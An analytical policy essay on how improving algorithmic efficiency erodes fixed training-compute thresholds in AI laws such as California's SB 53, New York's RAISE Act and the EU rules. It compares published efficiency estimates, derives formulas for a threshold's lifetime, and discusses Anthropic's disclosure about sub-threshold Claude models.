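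Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, thought the figure was an overestimate for other reasons. Developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, test questions leak into training data, and later models are more likely to have had reasoning training, which teaches them to work through a problem at length before answering. Scher asked why reasoning training shouldn't count as progress, as a switch to a better network design would, but acknowledged that the comparison may be unfair if later models use less compute in training and make up for it by using more when they answer. For a law that counts only training compute, I would side with Scher and count reasoning training as progress, because a reasoning model under the threshold is just as capable wherever its developer spends the rest of the compute.

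With so few models at each capability level, one unusual pair can produce an absurdly high estimate of how fast the required compute falls. Ho's essay gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI's Grok 4. GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If the required compute fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of about 240 million in a year.

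Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, accounting for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and offers the figure as a judgement. One simple comparison gives a lower estimate of two- to fivefold a year. It is based on gpt-oss-20b, a small model OpenAI released in 2025, which used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scored far higher on a broad knowledge test.

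The reasoning models released since September 2024 give reason to doubt rates based only on older data. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Some of that rise came from extra compute, so it isn't a direct measure of efficiency, but a regression on data ending in 2023 doesn't include the change at all.

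### Testing innovations one at a time

A tenfold gain in efficiency each year is hard to explain by the changes engineers have made. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model's methods would be about a million times as efficient, but the two designs don't look that different. Experiments can show where such gains come from.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with one innovation removed or replaced at a time and measured how much more compute each needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the innovations was only 7.9 times as efficient as the old design, because the improvements partly overlap.

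That is far short of 22,000, so Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the gains grow with the size of the training run. They compared the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher level that took more compute to reach. But when they removed several later refinements from the transformer, the loss in efficiency was about the same at every scale they tested.

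Extending these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year:

| Source of the gain | Factor at 2023 compute levels |
|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with an early transformer | 352 |
| Balancing model size and training data better | 3.7 |
| Innovations whose benefit doesn't depend on scale | 2.6 |

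The second row refers to a change in 2022, when researchers found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of data they used. On a logarithmic scale, the first two rows account for 88% of the gain. At 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only about twentyfold.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates scale dependence with a hypothetical algorithm that doubles efficiency at 10^15 operations and multiplies it by 1,000 at 10^25. A test at the smaller scale would not show how large the gain is at the larger one. When gains depend on scale, measured efficiency can also rise steadily with hardly any new discoveries, because developers are running the same few algorithms with ever more compute.

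Gundlach and colleagues show how much the choice of baseline can distort a measured rate of progress. They consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network to handle each token. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs trained with the same compute, but it stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers, so the yearly rate of progress is zero by that measure. A regulator who uses a rate measured from a 2012 baseline may be counting gains that every developer already has.

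The extrapolation is the weak point, because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters and the LSTM trend has to be extended by about five orders of magnitude to reach 2023 compute budgets. A slightly different slope would change the total a lot. The experiments also left out post-training and didn't test better data.

Patel and Han (2026) did test the effect of better data, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a public training recipe and a public collection of text. They trained models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Changing both together cut it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. As in the earlier experiments,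 this is well below the product of the separate gains, which here is 44-fold.

Patel and Han list several reasons why their estimate of 1.57 is lower than the usual threefold. Their models were too small to benefit from some innovations, their chosen recipes weren't necessarily the best of each year, and they didn't test synthetic data. However, using small models could overstate the gains from better data, since poor text may hurt large models less.

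The NanoGPT speedrun is a similar, informal public contest. Entrants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time on the same set of chips, and they publish their code, which gives a clear record of progress. But the contest measures time, so entrants can also win by making fuller use of the chips without reducing the number of operations. The model is also so small that techniques that speed up its training may not carry over to large training runs. A falling record is therefore weak evidence for the g that a legal threshold needs.

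### Why the figures differ

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) is the most recent attempt to combine the evidence. It pools four estimates into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of running models, because the paper is about how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips could support. The other half is split equally among the image-recognition estimate, Ho and colleagues' regression, and the part of Gundlach and colleagues' gains that doesn't depend on scale. Averaging only those three in the same way gives about 1.9-fold a year, which is closer to the rate needed for a training-compute threshold, although the three estimates still measure different things.

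| Estimate | What it measures | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching a 2012 image classifier | 1.7× | – |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 1.5–64× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark scores | 6× | 2–50× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Length of tasks completed | 3.5× | 2–40× |
| Scher, median | Matching an existing benchmark score | 16× | – |
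| Scher, own expectation | Matching an existing benchmark score | 20× | 2–200× |
| Ho, best guess | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments extended to 2023 budgets | 2.1× | – |
| Patel and Han | Small experiments on data and recipes | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |
| Tadepalli | Pool of training and running costs | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |

The ranges aren't directly comparable. Patel and Han's is the narrowest because it covers one standard deviation of error within their experiment and excludes uncertainty about whether the result holds for larger models.

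The largest difference is between catch-up progress and frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match what another developer has already done, while frontier progress is the efficiency gain that lets a leading developer do something new. Catching up is easier because the follower knows the goal is reachable and can often learn from the leader's published methods or model outputs. Scher measured catch-up progress explicitly, which helps explain why those figures are the highest.

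Distillation widens this gap. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took about 3% as much compute to train. Distillation requires an existing larger model, so followers can use it but the first developer to reach a capability can't. Studies usually count only the smaller model's training compute, which makes distillation look like a large gain in efficiency.

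Whether a study of distillation should count the compute used to train the stronger model depends on the law. The EU doesn't count that compute, so a rate that includes distillation but omits the stronger model's training correctly describes how fast capable models can fall below the EU's threshold. If a law made developers count it, the same rate would be too fast. The EU does count the compute spent on producing private synthetic data, so a study that omits this compute will overstate how far the legally counted total falls.

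The estimated rate also depends on how capability is measured. Text prediction improves smoothly and is hard to game, but it misses most of what post-training adds. Benchmarks capture those gains, but their scores also rise when developers tune models for the test. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics benchmarks by as much as they would have with about ten times the training compute. There is too little public data on post-training compute to convert such gains into a reliable yearly rate.

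Scale affects the experiments most. If the best innovations help mainly in large runs, tests on small models will find slow progress even when the leading developers are improving quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while developers have enough compute to use them. The paper adds that researchers facing a lasting limit on compute might instead look for algorithms that suit small runs. If so, past rates would be a poor guide to progress under a strict cap, though a disclosure rule gives developers much less reason to look for such algorithms.

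Estimates that agree may not support each other, because they can measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, makes this point about three well-known figures of about three- to fourfold a year. One of them comes from the price of running models. Tadepalli cites price drops of between ninefold and 900-fold a year for a fixed level of performance, but these also reflect cheaper chips, competition and distillation. The study Tadepalli relies on found a drop of about threefold a year after removing hardware and market effects. None of these price figures belongs in a calculation about training compute.

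### Which rate to use for which tier

A danger-based tier needs a catch-up rate because it has to cover later developers who reproduce a dangerous ability with less compute. Gains from better data, distillation and post-training should all count, since a model built with them is no less dangerous. Ho's tenfold estimate is the most suitable central figure because it is meant to cover all of training, but it is too uncertain to use alone. Drafters should also check their rule against threefold, the long-standing estimate for pretraining, and twentyfold, the rate Scher expects for catch-up. Sixtyfold is better kept as a stress test.

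The experimental rates of 1.6- to 2.1-fold are too low for this purpose because they omit several ways a follower can save compute. They are still a reason not to extrapolate a fast rate too far. A tenfold annual fall would lower a threshold from 10^26 to 10^20 operations in six years, and the scaling experiments give good reason to doubt that today's methods work as well on runs that small. A regulator should start from a model that exists when the law passes and measure again every year or two, to avoid relying on long extrapolations or on gains that developers made before the law existed.

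None of these studies measured how quickly the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls. They used general benchmarks instead, which could overstate or understate that rate. When the tier's duties are light, it makes sense to lean towards a faster rate, since wrongly covering a harmless model then places little burden on its developer.

A tier meant to cover frontier models mostly doesn't need g, the rate at which the compute needed for a capability falls. If the law defines the frontier by the size of training runs, the regulator should raise the threshold in line with raw compute, which grows four- to fivefold a year. If the law defines it by capability, as the EU does, the regulator can look up how much compute the most capable current models used and base the threshold on that.

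The efficiency rate matters for a frontier-based tier only for comparing the effective compute of leading models from different years. Scher's rates don't suit that comparison, because much of what helps developers behind the frontier doesn't help the leader. A more reasonable range is three- to sixfold a year, from the regression on text prediction and the main analysis of benchmark scores. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the sixfold estimate but makes a more cautious assumption, that effective compute grows tenfold a year in total. With raw compute growing about fourfold a year, that leaves roughly 2.5-fold for better algorithms.

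## Calculating how long a threshold lasts

Once a regulator has chosen an efficiency rate, it can estimate how long a danger-based threshold will last before developers can reach the dangerous capability below it. Let C0 be the compute that the capability needed when it first appeared, T the threshold and g the efficiency rate. After t years, the compute needed is:

C(t) = C0 / g^t

The threshold expires when this falls to T, which happens when g^t = C0/T. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the lifetime in years:

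t = ln(C0/T) / ln g

Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations, and the legislature sets the threshold ten times lower, at 10^25. At g = 3, the threshold lasts ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years. At g = 10, it lasts exactly one year, and at g = 60, the highest published estimate, it lasts under seven months.

The ratio C0/T is the threshold's margin. The table gives lifetimes in months for several margins.

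| Margin (C0/T) | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 20 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 5.7 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 25 | 12 | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| 30 | 37 | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| 100 | 50 | 24 | 18 | 13 |

A threshold set exactly at C0 has no margin, so it begins to fail with the first improvement in methods. Lawmakers can easily make this mistake, because the obvious number to write into a law is the compute of the model that caused the concern. A threshold above C0 has a negative lifetime, meaning that models trained with less compute than the threshold could have the capability from the start.

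Lowering the threshold further extends its lifetime only slowly. Increasing the margin from 10 to 100 just doubles the lifetime, and the tier then also covers every model in another tenfold range of compute.

A threshold's lifetime is counted from when the capability first appears, not from when the law takes effect. If testers take a year to recognise the danger and the legislature takes another year to act, then at g = 3 the compute needed for that capability has already fallen ninefold, which uses up nearly all of a tenfold margin.

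The formula gives the earliest date at which someone using the best available methods could train a model with the capability using less compute than the threshold. Many developers don't have those methods, so the first such model may come later.

### Uncertainty about the starting point and the rate

Regulators can rarely observe C0 directly. They may know that a model trained with 10^26 operations has a capability and that a similar one trained with 10^25 lacks it, which places C0 between those two values. A threshold of 10^25 then has a margin between 1 and 10, so at g = 3 it could last between 0 and 2.1 years.

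If the true C0 is lower than the estimate by a factor of k, the lifetime is shorter by ln k / ln g years, whatever the threshold. Overestimating C0 threefold shortens the lifetime by one year at g = 3 and by less than six months at g = 10. Epoch AI's method of estimating compute from test scores is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which could shift the calculated lifetime by about nine months at g = 3.

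C0 is also likely to be too high if the first model to show a capability used more compute than it needed. Regulators have to measure C0 and T in the same way, but *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that there is no agreed standard, and that published estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run. If a law also counts later training, C0 has to include it.

An error in g lengthens or shortens the whole lifetime. Under Ho's 80% interval for all of training, from twofold to fiftyfold a year, a threshold with a tenfold margin lasts between seven months and 3.3 years. If C0 could also be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the range widens to between just under four months and almost five years. Both errors are unlikely to be that large at once, but the range is too wide for a legislature to rely on a single expiry date.

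DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train. In the online discussion of MIRI's estimate, one of the post's critics predicted that a year later a developer could match the model's benchmark score with about 3 × 10^23 operations, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. On those figures, a threshold set at a tenth of the original model's training compute would last about 11 months, or between 7 and 21 months across the interval. If benchmark scores exaggerate progress, as Shah argued, the threshold would last longer.

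The short end of the range matters most for planning a review, because a regulator that waits for the central estimate has roughly an even chance of finding that the threshold has already expired. Checking too early wastes some effort.

The formula also works in reverse. To last t years, a threshold must be no higher than:

T = C0 / g^t

If C0 is 10^26 and g is 10, a threshold meant to last three years would have to start at 10^23. The European Commission normally considers a language model general-purpose only above that level, so the tier would include almost every general-purpose language model. A threshold meant to last one year could start at 10^25.

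SB 53 doesn't give a C0 for any of the harms it lists, so nobody can calculate the lifetime of its 10^26 threshold from the statute. A legislature could fix this by recording which capability it had in mind and how much compute it believed that capability required.

### Gains that need little extra training compute

Developers can also make a model more capable without a matching rise in the training compute that the law counts. They can improve its post-training, let it reason for longer when it answers, or train it on the outputs of a stronger model. To include these gains, let m be the factor by which they cut the counted compute needed for the capability:

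t = ln(C0/(mT)) / ln g

With a tenfold margin, m = 5 and g = 3, the threshold lasts ln 2 / ln 3 ≈ 0.63 years, or under eight months, down from the original 2.1 years. If m is as large as the margin, the duration falls to zero.

Studies usually report how much a technique improves a model, but m also depends on what the technique costs. Suppose a technique makes a model as good as one trained with G times the compute, and adds a fraction f to the counted total. Then:

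m = G / (1 + f)

A tenfold gain that adds 20% to training compute gives m = 10/1.2 ≈ 8.3. If the same gain took as much compute as the original training, m would be 5. Counting post-training compute therefore helps a regulator only to the extent that post-training uses a lot of compute.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) used results from other papers to estimate the "compute-equivalent gain" of many techniques, which is the G in this formula. Most techniques improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold would, and some as much as increasing it more than twentyfold. Any extra training usually used less than 1% of the compute of the original run.

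One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters whose developers taught it to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The added training used about 0.1% as much compute as the model's original training. Prompting models to work through problems step by step needed no training and improved results on many benchmarks as much as a more than ninefold increase in training compute would, but each answer took about ten times as much compute.

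These figures are too uneven to use directly. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tests. An extrapolation for one mathematics model gave 1.2 million, which Davidson and colleagues considered implausible. Gains this large arise when extra compute barely improves a score, because an improvement from any other source then looks enormous by comparison. Researchers may also choose benchmarks that favor their own technique, and many techniques help only in a narrow field, so that access to a calculator, for example, won't help a model plan a cyberattack.

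How long a threshold lasts depends on how much less compute an improved model needs to match an ordinary one. Davidson and colleagues instead estimated how much more compute an ordinary model would need to match an improved one, and they note that the two answers differ if the gain changes with model size. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* uses the definition that suits a threshold, in which a twofold gain means reaching the same result with half the compute.

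For these reasons, m = 5 is a reasonable round figure for the techniques of 2023, but it does not measure how much they helped with dangerous tasks.

### Reasoning models

The biggest change since then has been reasoning training. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) estimated its value by comparing OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, with its likely predecessor, GPT-4o. It fitted a curve to the scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models, then used the curve to estimate how much pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1.

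On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the gain was about ninefold. Across two mathematics tests and several other pairs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, the central estimate was around tenfold, with a range from no gain to a hundredfold. Reasoning training most likely added less than 20% to the compute of the OpenAI models.

About half of the gain seems to come from the training and half from the longer thinking it makes possible. Epoch AI estimated this split from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which users could run with or without extended thinking. If a tenfold gain splits equally, each part is about 3.2-fold, since 3.2 × 3.2 ≈ 10. Extended thinking made the model's answers 10 to 20 times as long. Whoever runs the model must supply the extra compute, and a law based on training compute doesn't count it.

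The estimate depends on guesses about which models to pair. Epoch AI assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training, and it ignored other improvements from the same period. But reasoning helped in most fields, and only about 10% of the benchmarks with suitable pairs of models showed essentially no improvement. The gains were largest in mathematics and programming, where computers can easily check answers, which gives a clear training signal. If that pattern holds for dangerous abilities, m should be higher for cyberattacks than for persuasive writing.

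The tenfold figure calls for caution because some of the improvement on benchmarks may reflect abilities the model already had. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that a short period of reinforcement learning mainly taught a model to present its answers in the expected format. About 86% of the measured changes inside the model were complete within the first 50 training steps. When the researchers continued for 2,000 steps from an apparent plateau, accuracy rose from 30% to 41%, which they considered a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

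*Select and Improve* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, found that the largest gains came from reinforcement learning selecting among reasoning patterns already in the pretraining data, and it observed no new patterns. This suggests a limit on m, because a small model that never learned the relevant patterns has nothing for later training to select. But this limit gives regulators little reassurance, because if a model has a dangerous ability that its developer failed to find, a technique that needs little compute to bring it out can be as harmful as one that creates it.

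The multiplier may also change with the size of the model. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often benefit more from these techniques. By contrast, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which post-training gains levelled off as compute increased. Its own experiments varied the compute for both stages and found that the amount of pretraining changes how much a model learns from reinforcement learning afterwards. If m varies with size, the threshold expires when

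m(T) × T × g^t = C0

where m(T) is the multiplier for models trained with about as much compute as the threshold. A regulator should therefore test post-training methods on models near the threshold. Results from the largest models could be misleading in either direction.

Developers are also spending more on post-training. For GPT-5, OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. If the law counts the extra compute, growth in post-training raises f and lowers m for the same gain.

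### Distilled models

Distillation is harder to handle because the smaller model's compute count may leave out its largest input, the stronger model. Davidson and colleagues give the example of Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that Microsoft researchers trained on detailed explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests, although ChatGPT had probably taken about ten times as much compute to train. The additional training used about 2.5% as much compute as Orca's original run.

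That gives m = 10/1.025 ≈ 9.8, but the tenfold figure is uncertain. OpenAI hadn't disclosed ChatGPT's training compute, so Davidson and colleagues took the middle of a range from 4 to 24 times Orca's. The two models also differed in design and training data. A distilled model may improve only on the kinds of task its training examples cover, although Orca seemed unusually general.

More recent evidence doesn't isolate the effect of distillation, partly because distillation is hard to separate from reasoning training. DeepSeek trained its V3 model partly on the outputs of an early version of its reasoning model R1, and later built the released version of R1 on V3. Epoch AI cites this as one reason it couldn't produce a clean estimate for DeepSeek's models.

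One commenter on MIRI's post argued that if distillation explains much of the fast catch-up, the consequences for governance are less serious, because someone must first train a large model. This is partly right, since the large model's developer is probably already in the tier and the regulator can require it to protect the model and test it for dangerous abilities. But once the large model's outputs are widely available, a threshold on the training compute of a smaller model trained on them does little to limit who can reproduce the capability.

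The table applies these values of m to a threshold with a tenfold margin at g = 3.

| Gain | G | Added training compute (f) | m | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 25 months |
| Typical technique, 2023 | 5 | under 1% | 5 | under 8 months |
| Reasoning training without long thinking | 3.2 | 20% | 2.6 | 15 months |
| Reasoning training with long thinking | 10 | 20% | 8.3 | 2 months |
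| Distillation, as with Orca | 10 | 2.5% | 9.8 | about a week |

The last two lifetimes are so short because m nearly equals the margin, which also makes them sensitive to small changes in m. If the gain from reasoning were fivefold instead of tenfold, the threshold would last ten months. A tenfold margin may be enough for gradual progress in pretraining, but a single advance can use it up.

Multiplying the rows together would probably overstate the total. Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns when developers apply several techniques to the same task, though they lacked the data to test this.

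### Avoiding double counting

The multiplier m should include only gains not already counted in C0 or g. If the first model to show a dangerous capability was a reasoning model, its training compute already reflects the benefit of reasoning. Applying the full tenfold gain again would make the threshold's calculated life too short. For a threshold based on a 2026 reasoning model, m should cover only improvements made after that model.

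Older thresholds are different because they predate reasoning models. The 10^26 threshold dates from October 2023, almost a year before the first such model. If it had a tenfold margin for some capability at that time, steady progress at g = 3 would have reduced the margin to about 3.8 by September 2024, and an 8.3-fold gain from reasoning would have eliminated the rest.

Whether to apply the multiplier m depends on the choice of g. The threefold rate comes from studies of pretraining, so it needs m to account for post-training gains. Ho's tenfold estimate and the 16- to 60-fold rates in MIRI's analysis already include those gains, and MIRI's rates also reflect distillation. Applying m to these rates would count the same improvements twice, unless m covers only a sudden advance beyond the trend.

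With a tenfold margin, a threshold lasts just under eight months if g = 3 and m = 5, and a year if g = 10 with no multiplier. A multiplier takes effect all at once, while a higher rate spreads the gains over time. A cautious regulator can calculate both lifetimes and plan around the shorter one.

Davidson and colleagues propose a precaution for safety tests that is similar to a threshold's margin, which is measured in compute. Because new techniques may improve a model after its release, they suggest treating test results as a lower bound and leaving a "safety buffer", so that protective measures begin before a model reaches the level considered dangerous.

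### Which compute the law counts

The rules for counting compute determine how much of these gains ends up in m. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts reasoning training towards its 10^26 threshold because it includes later reinforcement learning. It doesn't count the computation a model uses to answer questions, and its definition doesn't mention synthetic data or distillation.

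SB 53 also defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. It is unclear how this applies when one company trains a model and another modifies it. The model's compute count includes the original training run, but the second company may have used very little compute.

The European Commission counts compute more broadly. Its July 2025 guidelines treat all of a provider's work on a model after the large pretraining run begins as part of the same model, even after release. Suppose a provider trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and later adds 2 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 crosses the EU threshold. Providers whose models start below the threshold must therefore keep monitoring their compute. If a developer builds a model by merging or reusing existing weights, the compute that produced those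 weights counts too.

Besides the stronger model used in distillation, the guidelines exclude the compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data, since providers may be unable to tell such data apart from other public data. They also exclude separate reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. These exclusions make the count easier to calculate, but they leave more of the capability gain in m.

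Under the Commission's test, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of the new version if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, and the original is in the systemic-risk tier, the cutoff is a third of the EU threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A modified version of a model in that tier stays in the tier, and its new provider takes on the duties.

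California's vetoed 2024 bill, SB 1047, would similarly have treated a covered model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations (about a third of 10^26), according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*.

The evidence on reasoning models suggests that a one-third threshold is too high to identify every important change. Reasoning training gave roughly a tenfold gain for less than 20% more compute, and the techniques of 2023 usually needed less than 1%. The Commission admits that few modifications currently meet its test and describes it as forward-looking. However, the one-third figure is only an indication of what matters in principle, which is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

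Counting a model's deployment compute toward the threshold would not solve the problem. For a popular model, deployment compute can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, so the total would mostly measure the number of users. Capability depends more on how long the model can reason about one task. A regulator can account for this by testing models with generous reasoning time and using the results to estimate m.

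All these counts also depend on what developers report. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had set up an independent technical way to verify reported training compute. Underreporting has the same effect as a larger m, because the model appears to have used less compute than it did.

New York briefly adopted a rule for distilled models. The original text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from such a model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.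 Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendment removed both the cost requirement and the distillation clause. The amended text from the New York State Senate uses California's counting rule instead.

If 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, as Heim and Koessler estimated for 2024, the clause's $5 million limit would buy about 7 × 10^24. With a distillation gain like Orca's, a model could match an ordinary 10^26 model using about 10^25 operations, at a cost of roughly $7 million, so the clause would have covered it. But because the limit was in dollars, cheaper chips would have steadily raised the number of operations a developer could use before reaching it. Under the amended law, that model is outside the tier, so the margin in New York's threshold has to account for the whole distillation gain.

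## Leaving the number fixed in statute

The simplest design for a compute threshold is a number in the statute that stays the same until the legislature changes it. California, New York and Illinois have chosen this design. A fixed threshold can stop covering a dangerous capability within a year or two, but it has advantages over one that moves.

Developers can plan around a threshold fixed in statute. They decide the size of a large training run well in advance, and if only a new act can change the threshold, they already know which duties will apply to the finished model.

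Courts can apply a fixed number without ruling on how capable a model is. Under SB 53, a model is in the tier if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it, which a court can check against the developer's and cloud provider's records. A test like the EU's, which compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models, invites disputes between expert witnesses.

An agency also cannot quietly weaken a threshold fixed in statute, because changing a statute takes a public legislative vote. The first 10^26 threshold rested on an executive order, so a new president could remove it with a signature. When New York dropped its rule on distilled models in 2026, anyone could read the amendment and see what it removed.

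The same protection stops an agency from tightening the number, which is partly why SB 53 has a fixed one. An earlier version let the state's Attorney General adjust the bill's definitions by regulation. According to the California Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers removed that power to address opponents' concerns. They also excluded models below the compute threshold and raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. A fixed number benefits any company whose training is becoming more efficient, because its models can drop out of the tier without anyone persuading a regulator.

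### How 10^26 became the standard

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained on DNA or RNA data, as the policy analyst Dean Ball recounted in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 at the time, so nobody had measured a dangerous capability at that level, and the number began as a guess about where new dangers might appear. The first publicly known model to reach it was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations.

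Other rules then adopted the same threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* notes that the federal AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule, used 10^26 to identify the "controlled models" it restricted. California's SB 1047 used it too. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security", as quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws. High thresholds are common in American bills, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

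Because training methods kept improving, the same number corresponded to a more capable model in each later law that copied it. The table shows how much compute a developer would have needed at each date to match a model trained with 10^26 operations in October 2023, at two of the efficiency rates discussed earlier.

| Date | Event | Months since October 2023 | Compute needed at g = 3 | Compute needed at g = 10 |
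|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Executive order | 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | 23 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| December 2025 | New York enacts the RAISE Act | 26 | 9 × 10^24 | 7 × 10^23 |
| July 2026 | Illinois enacts SB 315 | 33 | 5 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^23 |
| December 2026 | Present | 38 | 3 × 10^24 | 7 × 10^22 |

The last column is a long extrapolation from an uncertain rate, so its lowest figures are not very reliable. But even if efficiency improved only threefold a year, California's legislature would have needed a threshold of about 10^25 to cover what the executive order covered two years earlier, and Illinois would have needed about half that.

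### Anthropic's disclosure

The main evidence so far about how well the fixed number works came on 4 December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and some took far less. They include models that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that McCandlish credited recent gains largely to better algorithms and expects the gains to speed up as AI does more of the research. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing this information would put Anthropic at some disadvantage against its competitors, since AI companies usually keep such figures secret.

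*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a longer argument that Anthropic's chief scientist published the same day, is mainly about whether companies should limit their models by pretraining loss. But it also says that total training compute now reflects capability much less well than loss does, as the Chinese outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan thinks a developer may in future be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26, even if it doesn't limit the pace of its research. Compute would still matter a great deal, because the developer would use it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A threshold that counts one model's training run would miss much of this compute.

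In its disclosure, Anthropic gave no totals for individual models and did not name the ones below the threshold. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification from McCandlish that the figure includes post-training, which brings it close to the count that SB 53 prescribes. Anthropic hasn't explained the rest of its accounting. Suppose a model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and its developer spent another 2 × 10^25 generating private synthetic data for it. The EU's method would give 1.1 × 10^26. SB 53's definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so under that law the developer could report 9 × 10^25 and stay out of the tier.

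McCandlish's statement leaves open whether Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, fell below the line. In the same forum thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" is compatible with these two having used more than 10^26, and guesses that the models below it include several versions of the mid-sized Opus. If Nesov is right, the state tier still covers the strongest Claude models but misses those just behind them. If Mythos and Fable also used less than 10^26, the tier misses some of the most capable models in the world.

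Outsiders had expected higher numbers. Nesov's earlier guess for the Opus 4 models was about 3 × 10^26, and forecasters expected about two dozen models above 10^26 by the end of 2026. The disclosure suggests that estimates based on the prices and test scores of recent models can be several times too high, but it doesn't refute the forecast, since it concerns only one company.

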